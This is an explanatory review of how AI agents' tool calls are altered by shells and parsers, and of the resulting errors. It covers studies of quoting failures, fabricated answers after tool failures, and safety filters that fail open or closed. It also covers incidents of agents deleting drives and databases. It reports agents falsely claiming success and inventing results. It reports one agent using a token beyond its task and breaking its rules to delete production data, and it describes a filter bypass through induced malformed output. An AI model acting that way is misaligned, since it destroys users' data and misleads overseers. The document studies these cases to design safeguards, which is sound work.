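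A researcher who reads only the transcript will probably blame the command when a syntax error follows it. To measure this bias, two people labelled a sample of failures by cause. They agreed on the cause of 102, and attributed 56 of those to the route. A language model that judged each failure from the whole transcript at once attributed 97 of the 102 (95.1%) to the agent's model. With two other prompting methods, the judge attributed failures to the route more often but did little better than chance. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, but a stronger one would also lack any record of what each hop received.

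The researchers sampled separately from the failures their method had attributed to each cause, so the 56 in 102 does not estimate how often the route is at fault. The 306 in 426 is a better guide, but it covers only parse errors and depends on their method. That method agreed well with the human labels, identifying 54 of the 56 route failures and wrongly attributing one other failure to the route.

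Misleading errors also lead agents to spoil correct work. In one experiment, 13 models had to save a program change along with a description containing quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but PowerShell mangled it. Only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended description, and 19 ended with the agent claiming success after failing.

Comparisons between models can go wrong for the same reason. On tasks that required several dependent calls, Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more than Hermes-3 when both used direct JSON calls, but 2 fewer when their calls went through one of the PowerShell routes. After the researchers repaired that route, Qwen was 5 ahead, so a developer who relied on the unrepaired score would have chosen Hermes-3 because its calls happened to get through intact.

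### One extra parser

In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a second parser by holding the model's answer fixed. They gave models 56 tasks that a single Bash command can solve, such as writing a file whose exact contents include quotation marks. They ran each command once directly and once inside `bash -c "..."`, where an outer shell reads the command before the inner one does, and checked the final state of the files. Tools that send commands to remote machines or containers often add such a layer.

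The wrapper lowered success rates by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across all eight model configurations. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 94.6% to 30.4%. Since the commands were identical, the model cannot have caused the difference. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of failed executions returned a success code, so a harness that checks only the code would miss these failures. The tasks focus on known hazards, so these figures do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary work. They do confirm the mechanism without relying on Yang and colleagues' tools.

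Adding one sentence about the wrapper to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt raised the model's success rate inside the wrapper to 91.1%, but only 55.4% of the same rewritten commands worked when run directly. A developer who blames the model and trains it to add more backslashes could therefore break every route without a second parser. It is better to fix the harness. When Li and colleagues correctly escaped each command where the wrapper inserts it, every result matched the direct run.

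The same mistake can happen outside shells. Pasting the same commands into a JSON string without escaping them lowered scores by 51.8 to 66.1 points, while using a proper JSON writer did not lower them.

### Repairing the route, or refusing the call

INTACT, Yang and colleagues' repair tool, delivers a call in a form that the faulty hop does not parse. For Claude Code's Bash tool, it saves the command in a file and has Bash run it, so the command bypasses the part of Git Bash that cuts arguments and merges backslashes. For PowerShell, it escapes quotation marks by the receiving program's rules and, where the wrapper would also remove them, encodes the entire command in letters and digits. Adding more quotation marks everywhere is not enough, because the next parser may strip those too.

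Some calls have no safe form. For example, cmd.exe ends a command at the first line break, so it cannot take a script of several lines. INTACT refuses such a call and reports what did not run and why. Otherwise, cmd.exe would run only the first line and might report success. After a refusal, the agent has to try again, but it has accurate information about what happened.

To measure recovery, the researchers selected 173 pairs of tasks that differed in one hazardous piece of text. In each pair, the agent had solved the harmless version and failed the hazardous one, and the route had changed a call. They replayed the recorded actions with the route repaired, and 137 of the 173 tasks passed (79.2%). Of the other 36, 22 failed at an action that no hop had changed, and in 12 the agent had already given up after a misleading error. As a control, they repaired the route in 187 failures without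 a changed call, and none of those tasks passed. The 79.2% is therefore INTACT's recovery rate for failures in which the route changed a call, not for all agent failures.

Telling the agent what had happened worked less well. The two Qwen2.5 models did not solve significantly more multi-step tasks when the tool result showed the command as sent and as received. These models are much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, which adapted well to a warning given in advance, but even a strong model needs information about the exact route each time.

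Yang and colleagues have an interest in the tool's success because they have deployed it in a company's commercial desktop agent and released versions for general use. Their control group and the independent results from *QuoteBench* make the basic claim credible. The evidence of everyday benefit is narrower. In the developers' later sessions, the tool rerouted 3,577 calls, including all 227 that the usual route would have changed, and added about four milliseconds to each.

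A repair of this kind can create a new risk at the approval step. Many harnesses check a command against permission rules, or show it to the user, before running it. If the repair replaces the command with an instruction to run a file before this check, a rule applied only to the replacement cannot distinguish a search from a deletion. Yang and colleagues therefore require harnesses to apply the permission rules to the original call, as their Claude Code version does. An unrepaired route causes the opposite problem, because the user approves one command and the computer runs another.

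### When the model's call is wrong

INTACT assumes that the emitted call is correct. When a call violates the schema, the harness has to either infer the intended call or request a new one. Claude Code silently repairs the call by dropping unknown fields, while Pi rejects them and requests a new attempt.

*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* in effect compares these two policies through its lenient and strict scoring on 2,748 tasks, such as setting a thermostat. Under strict scoring, the model received an error and could retry.

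Lenient scoring, which carried out the native call behind a faulty one, helped most with fully merged tools. It raised Qwen3-4B's success by 38 points, in addition to the large gain for Qwen3-30B-A3B. But it lowered Qwen2.5-14B's success by 13 points when each kind of device had its own merged tool, and Qwen2.5-32B's by 11 points when the agent was supposed to look up a function's arguments before calling it. A likely reason for the second loss is that carrying out a guessed call lets the model skip the lookup, whereas an error prompts it to check the arguments.

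Silent repair never gained more than two points for the two newest open models in the comparison, both from the Qwen3.5 family, and in one setting rejection scored six points higher. Repair has little to fix when a model rarely confuses tool names. The scores also count every failed task equally, so a rejected call that never succeeds and changes nothing counts the same as an executed call that changes the wrong device.

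The researchers built every variant from known native actions, which gave lenient scoring an advantage that a working harness may lack. If a model writes `folder_path` where the schema says `path`, a harness can rename the field with little risk, but dropping `dry_run` is riskier. A reasonable rule is to repair a call only if the repair preserves every part of it, and to reject it otherwise.

Developers must also decide what the harness leaves in the conversation after a repair. In separate tests on existing benchmarks, when the history showed the translated native calls, the model copied the native names on its next turn, and those calls broke the schema. Keeping the model's exact output in the history avoids this, but it leaves the original mistake for the model to imitate.

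Rejecting invalid calls may also teach models better habits. In separate training runs, Qwen3-4B practised one awkward tool format and was then tested on another that required looking up arguments. It succeeded on 49% of those tasks if the training environment had rejected invalid calls and on 9% if it had executed them, which gives some support to the forgiving-harness hypothesis. Errors worked as well without an explanation as with one. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

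### Results on the way back

A call can run as intended and still mislead the user, because many agents pass the tool's result through the model before showing it, and the model can miscopy data that the software held correctly. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, measured these errors in an AI travel agent used by real customers. The model received saved flight data and only had to present it. Across three output formats, 11% to 13% of the table cells were wrong, with altered times, shortened names or missing rows, and the system reported no error.

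JSON preserved values no better than an ordinary text table, because a schema does not check values against their source. Sending the data straight from the tool to the user's screen, with the model's commentary alongside, necessarily preserved every value because the model never rewrote them.

The errors grow with the size of the table and can carry over from one turn to the next. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, ran 24 multi-turn conversations three times each on two versions of the agent. One version put the full results into the model's context and had the model write out every new table. The other stored the results separately and had the model write only filter settings, such as "departing after noon", which ordinary code applied. The first version gave a fully correct table in 45.7% of 339 turns, and the second in 92.3%.

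To isolate the effect of list length, Hoang asked for afternoon departures from the first few rows of the same flight lists and then from longer portions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83% of the time with 5 rows and 6% of the time with 100. The version that stored the results made no errors in this test. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro handled longer lists better but was right only half the time with 198 rows.

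In most failures, every row was real but the selection was wrong. In one conversation, the model copied only 55 of 74 flights. When the user asked for afternoon flights, it worked from this shortened list and returned 45 flights instead of the correct 11. A person comparing prices would have had no reason to suspect either table.

Hoang marks a whole turn wrong if one row is missing. With partial credit for correct fields, the first version scores 82.7% and the second 98.2%. Hoang works for the company that runs the agent and uses the second version. Still, the design avoids a whole class of errors, and the remaining failures, mostly wrong filter settings, return real flights.

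If a tool fails, the model may invent an answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced faults into 2,100 runs of four agents that used real files, databases and a local web server. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents invented answers in up to 38% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data, but usually admitted failure when it denied the request outright. This is another reason to refuse a call that the route would cut short.

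A program that checked answers against the tools' output and told the agent what to correct reduced such fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct recoveries from 45.6% to 56.3%. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that models also repeat corrupted values or read missing data as zero. Changing the prompt can help too. The instructions that worked named something the model could do instead of answering, which gave it an acceptable way to report that it had no value, as a schema with a refusal option does.

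### When a safety filter's verdict does not parse

Some harnesses ask a second model whether a request or action is allowed. The second model's answer is also a structured output, usually a word such as ALLOW or BLOCK, so it can be malformed too. When it is, the harness must either allow the request or action (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model. It found that 48% of the model outputs determine what the program does next or run as code, and no person sees 73% of those. One agent, STORM, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." followed by a reason. The program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies with a lower-case "no" or a refusal such as "I can't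 help with that".

In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) describe a filter that stops programmers from sending passwords and confidential data to a coding agent. The filter fails closed, meaning that a prompt is blocked if the filter times out, returns text that does not parse or gives an unknown verdict. They argue that wrongly blocking a prompt does less harm than letting a password through, because it wastes only a little of the programmer's time, while nobody can take back a password once it has been sent.

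Whether the filter blocks or allows a prompt when its model returns invalid JSON affects many decisions. In a test of 368 sensitive and 559 harmless prompts, the filter's main model returned valid JSON for 834 of the 927 (about 90%). A fallback program extracted verdicts from the other 93 replies, so the published error rates do not show the effect of blocking or allowing all 93 prompts. If the invalid replies were spread evenly across the test, allowing those prompts (failing open) would release about 37 sensitive ones, and blocking them (failing closed) would stop about 56 harmless ones.

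Invalid outputs are unlikely to be spread evenly across inputs. In the labelling study described earlier, all eight came from harmful prompts. A filter may likewise break its format most often on the material it is meant to catch. An attacker can also cause these failures deliberately. If the harness fails open, text hidden in a web page can get past the filter by making it write something unreadable, even if the text can't make it write ALLOW.

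If the filter fails closed, the same attacker could stop the agent from working at all. Retrying the filter a few times before blocking reduces accidental stoppages, and a better model may avoid most of them. With the same policy text, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ministral 8B returned valid JSON every time, although both missed more sensitive prompts than the main model did. Constrained decoding would also guarantee a readable verdict, but if the grammar permitted only ALLOW and BLOCK, the harness couldn't detect a refusal.

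## When a malformed call causes harm

Most malformed calls do no damage because a parser or tool rejects them. The serious losses on public record come from agents that ran deletion commands on people's computers and servers. Users reported most of these cases on company forums or social media. The evidence about the cause ranges from a company's reading of the commands to a speculative explanation generated by the agent.

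### Deleted drives in Cursor

The best evidence of a formatting error that did serious harm concerns Cursor, a program in which AI agents write and run code. *Agent wiped D: drive instead of deleting one folder*, a bug report from 2026, describes the loss of about 80 GB of data. The user had asked the agent to turn a website into a desktop program, and later to delete the files it had downloaded for the job. The agent's first attempt to delete them failed because the program was still running and Windows had locked its files. The agent then tried `rmdir /s /q`, a command that deletes a folder and all its contents without asking for confirmation. The command deleted everything on the D: drive except folders that running programs were using. It bypassed the Recycle Bin, and the user never got the data back.

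The command ran without the user's approval. A Cursor representative replied that this "sounds like incorrect quoting in the PowerShell → cmd chain", in which one Windows shell starts another, and that the company was already tracking the bug. The representative was relying on the user's description, so this cause is likely but not confirmed.

*Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything* offers better evidence because its author posted a screenshot of the agent's commands. The user had asked only for a copy of a code repository. The agent suspected that part of an old build folder remained and tried to clear it. Cursor's representative concluded from the commands that the way cmd handles escaped quotation marks had caused the path to collapse. The user lost documents and business files and had no backup.

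Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, explains how such a collapse works, using a Reddit user's account of the same mistake in OpenAI's Codex. Suppose the cleanup agent sends this command to PowerShell:

```powershell
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\work\old builds\""
```

In many programming languages, a backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark part of the text. PowerShell uses a backtick for this, so it treats the second quotation mark as the end of the text, and cmd receives only `rmdir /s /q \`. In cmd, a lone backslash means the top level of the current drive, so the agent deletes the contents of the drive instead of one folder.

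The tool call that carries this command is well formed. Its JSON parses, and the schema requires only a string, so strict mode would allow it. A tool like INTACT, which delivers a command as the model wrote it, would not help either, because the model wrote an escape that PowerShell does not use.

In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, from early 2026, a user lost over 350 GB when GPT-5.2 tried to remove a folder named `US` that had appeared by accident. The model blamed the quoting of Windows paths. That is only the model's explanation, but the log it cited supports it by showing attempts to delete folders at the top of the drive. Cursor staff gave the same cause for the loss in *Disk D wipe out*.

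A wiped drive does not prove a quoting error, however. In *Deleting all files from a disk using an agent*, an agent emptied a 1 TB disk while trying to remove an oddly named folder left over from a build, and nobody from Cursor explained why. In *Critical Windows Data-Loss Incident*, a user who had asked for work on the C: drive in August 2026 lost the contents of D:. The user was still asking Cursor for the exact command when a representative moved the conversation to email. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* includes a user's report of losing 700 GB, also without an established cause.

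### Google Antigravity

The evidence for the best-known case is weaker. In late 2025, a photographer in Greece asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear a project's cache, and it deleted everything on the D: drive. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the agent was in Turbo mode and did not ask for confirmation. The article relies on the user's Reddit post and video. The OECD's AI policy monitor entry, *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), classifies the event as an incident, but its summary is AI-generated.

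The path-parsing explanation comes from the agent and the user. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the agent reviewed its own logs and blamed a parsing error for sending the command to the top of the drive. The same account gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. If the model wrote that, the agent named the wrong target and no program misread the path. Only a record of the text at each step could show which happened. Audience Intelligence's *Clear the cache* reports that Google told The Register it was investigating. In *CRITICAL BUG*, another Antigravity user, who lost data on a C: drive, also diagnosed a "Path Parsing Failure", again without confirmation from Google.

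### Tool calls as file names in OpenClaw

The damage was slight in the one case where the tool calls themselves seem to have broken. A user of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, had set up an agent to search the web with Kimi K2.5, through OpenRouter and the host DeepInfra. Files and folders with names such as `. "path": "` and `.functions.write:0` then appeared in the agent's workspace.

*When Tool Call JSON Leaks Onto Your Filesystem*, by Wu Long, is a second-hand account that cites issue 56560 in OpenClaw's public tracker. Wu Long blames three successive failures. The model wrote broken calls. The parser, which assembles each call from pieces as they arrive, passed on fragments that never formed valid JSON. The file-writing tool then accepted paths containing quotation marks and line breaks.

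The list of files is good evidence that fragments became names, but it does not show that the parser was at fault. *Taming Tool Calling with Kimi K2.5* reports that, at one company, the same model put entire shell commands, and even the text of an email, into the path field. A call like that can be valid JSON, in which case the parser would be right to accept it. One of the stray OpenClaw folders was named `:mkdir -p `, which is part of a shell command and is consistent with the model having made the same mistake. The model's raw output would show whether the error came from the model or the parser.

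The user could delete the clutter. Wu Long considers it a smaller problem than the file-writing tool's misplaced reliance on the parser to pass on only valid requests. The fragments did little harm because they created new files without changing existing ones.

### Losses from well-formed calls

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers depend on, in nine seconds with a single request to the hosting company Railway. The company's founder described the event before anyone had recovered the data (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it found that a login credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting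 a storage volume, using an access token it had searched for and found in an unrelated file.

The request was correctly formatted. It named an existing volume, used a real operation, `volumeDelete`, and carried a working token. Railway's account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) reproduces the same request, so both companies agree on what the agent sent. When asked to explain its action, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, but a model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what caused the call.

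Several design choices made the mistake worse. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but immediately erased those deleted through its programming interface (API). Eleven days earlier, a Railway employee had explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost* to another customer who asked for help after a deletion.

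PocketOS lost the volume's backups along with it and had to restore a three-month-old copy. The next morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

In July 2026, users of GPT-5.6 Sol reported similar losses. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) lists several, including nearly every file on one Mac and a production database that the model destroyed while running tests nobody had requested. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained how the deletions most often happened (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said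 such deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even in an unprotected mode.

Sottiaux did not publish the command, but the error may have involved a detail of shell syntax. In `HOME=/tmp/build rm -rf "$HOME"`, for example, Bash fills in the old value of `$HOME` before the new one takes effect, so the command deletes the real home folder. A model that wrote this would have chosen the right target but misunderstood how the shell reads the line, much as in the Cursor cases.

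There is less doubt about the form of a command that Claude Code ran in December 2025:

```bash
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three items are project folders, and `~/` is the user's entire home folder. Willison (2025) quotes the command from Claude's own reading of the user's log, which does not explain why the model added `~/`.

| Case | What was lost | Apparent error | Who explained it |
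|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, D: drive | About 80 GB | Quoting between shells | Cursor, from the user's description |
| Cursor, C: drive | Documents and business files | Quoting between shells | Cursor, from a screenshot of the commands |
| Antigravity | Contents of a D: drive | Path parsing or wrong target | The agent and the user |
| OpenClaw | Nothing, but stray files appeared | Broken calls or nonsense paths | A blogger, from a bug report |
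| PocketOS | Production database, later recovered | Wrong target | Both companies |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Home folders | Wrong target, perhaps through shell syntax | OpenAI |
| Claude Code | Most of a user's home folder | Wrong target | Claude, from the user's log |

These cases cannot show what share of losses comes from formatting errors, because people report dramatic accidents and companies rarely publish the commands involved. But perfect formatting would clearly not have prevented some of the worst accidents. Formatting errors do not fully explain the Cursor cases either. In the C: drive case, the formatting error explains why the deletion spread so far, but not why an agent whose task was to copy a repository was deleting anything.

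### How an error becomes a loss

An error can cause a loss in one step or over several. In a one-step loss, the agent has the authority to do damage, nothing checks the real target before the action runs, and nobody can undo the result. The wiped drives were a one-step loss. The PocketOS incident was nearly one too, but Railway still had a copy of the data, so it caused days of disruption instead of permanent loss.

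A one-step loss can be obvious right away, but an error message prevents harm only if it appears before the damage is done. In the 350 GB case, the log filled with "Access is denied" messages for protected files while the command deleted the others. PocketOS contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion had already happened.

A silent error matters more when later steps depend on it. If merged backslashes cause the cleanup agent's search for `C:\work\builds` to return nothing, the agent may conclude that nobody needs the folder and delete it with a correctly formed command. Only the search was altered, and it was harmless in itself, so an investigator who looks only at the deletion will blame the model's judgement.

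A failure that produces an error can also lead to harm. In the 80 GB case, the first deletion failed with an error, and the agent then used a more forceful command. An agent can safely add a missing location to a weather request and retry, but when a deletion fails, something may be protecting the files for a good reason, and the agent should find out what before trying again.

### An illustrative estimate

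A rough calculation shows how rare events add up. Suppose agents make 100,000 calls, software alters 1% of them, 80% of the altered calls produce no error, and 0.1% of those are destructive:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 × 0.001 = 0.8 destructive events

If such events occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%. The six developers whose calls Yang and colleagues collected would take about 23 weeks to make that many shell calls. The inputs are assumptions, though the first two are fairly close to the rates that Yang and colleagues measured on Windows for all calls and for merged backslashes.

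The weak point is the last factor. A developer would probably estimate it from the share of all calls that delete something. Applying that share to altered calls assumes that software alters a deletion no more often than any other call. But deletion commands usually contain paths, and often quotation marks and backslashes, which are the characters most likely to change on the way. A better calculation starts with the deletions. If 0.1% of all calls delete something, there are 100 deletions, and the result depends on how many of those the route alters:

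| Deletions altered | Basis for the rate | Silent altered deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Same as for all calls | 0.8 |
| 12% | Claude Code's Bash tool, calls with risky text | 9.6 |
| 67% | The same tool, calls with paired backslashes | 53.6 |

The higher rates come from one tool on Windows, and Yang and colleagues did not measure them for deletions in particular. The expected harm is also lower because an altered path usually names a folder that does not exist, so the command deletes nothing. If only one altered deletion in ten reached something valuable, the 9.6 in the middle row would fall to about 1, close to the first estimate. The Cursor error is so dangerous because the remaining part of the path is a valid name for the whole drive.

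The 80% factor is also doubtful, because a one-step deletion does its damage whether or not an error follows. The calculation also leaves out losses that take several steps, such as the one that began with a faulty search. Finally, the risk varies too much between users for an average to describe it well. A Linux user whose commands arrive unchanged faces almost none, while a Windows user who lets the agent run everything automatically faces far more than the average.

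### Safeguards

A developer can often block a loss without knowing which program or model will make the mistake, because each safeguard removes one of the conditions:

| Safeguard | Condition it removes |
|---|---|
| Restricted folders, a sandbox or narrow access tokens | Authority to act |
| Human approval, or a program that checks the target | No check before execution |
| Looking at the actual result instead of the success code | Silence |
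| Backups, a recycle bin or delayed deletion | Irreversibility |
| Stopping after a failed or surprising step | Later steps that build on the error |

Limits on an agent's authority have to cover every way it can act. The user who lost 350 GB had turned on both of Cursor's file protections. A representative explained that these cover Cursor's built-in tools for editing and deleting files, but not terminal commands. A sandbox enforced by the operating system avoids this gap because it limits what any command can touch. Cursor's staff said in the C: drive thread that shell commands on Windows were not yet sandboxed. Vaughan notes that none of the reported GPT-5.6 deletions happened behind Codex's sandbox or its approval settings. This is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if anyone had published how many people use those settings.

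Access tokens also need limits. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens that cover only the projects a user selects. An agent could still damage the wrong thing inside a project it has permission to change, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is too strong.

Cursor's staff most often recommend that users confirm every command or let only listed commands run automatically. This would have given the photographer or the PocketOS team a chance to stop an obviously wrong deletion. Confirmation works less well against quoting errors, because the user sees the command before the shells interpret it. The faulty `rmdir` line shown earlier appears to name the right folder, so many users would approve it. Cursor's representative acknowledged in the C: drive thread that confirmation does not fully remove the risk.

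A stronger check would work out the final target of a deletion and block it if the target is the top of a drive, the home folder or anything outside the project. The user who lost a drive in August asked Cursor to show this target in a confirmation. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a short briefing that cites The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion before running it. Such a check has to interpret the command exactly as the shells will, or it may approve one path while the computer deletes another. A dedicated deletion tool that receives the path as a separate argument makes this easier, as long as the agent cannot switch to the terminal when the tool blocks a deletion.

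Instructions in the prompt are a much weaker check. PocketOS's agent broke its rules against destructive actions and then quoted them. Crane concludes that the service receiving a request has to enforce such limits, which is right for any action that could ruin a business.

Backups protect against every cause on the list, but only if the agent cannot reach them. PocketOS's volume backups were in the volume that the agent deleted. The user who lost the D: drive in August had used it for backups. Backups also need to be recent. The user who lost 350 GB had last made a full backup six weeks earlier and lost 19 days of work even after restoring what was possible.

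With delayed deletion, nobody has to remember to make a copy. Railway (2026) announced in its changelog that volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* describes a similar feature that keeps deleted files for seven days by default and up to 90, whether a person, a program or an automatic rule removed them. This feature would protect the old builds equally well whether a misplaced backslash or a bad decision caused the deletion. Someone still has to notice the loss in time, so a short window suits a crashed booking system better than an archive that nobody opens for months.

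Every incident described here involved files or databases, which people can back up in advance. A backup can't undo a drug dose or the movement of a robot's arm, so an agent that can trigger such actions needs limits and checks that work before the call runs.
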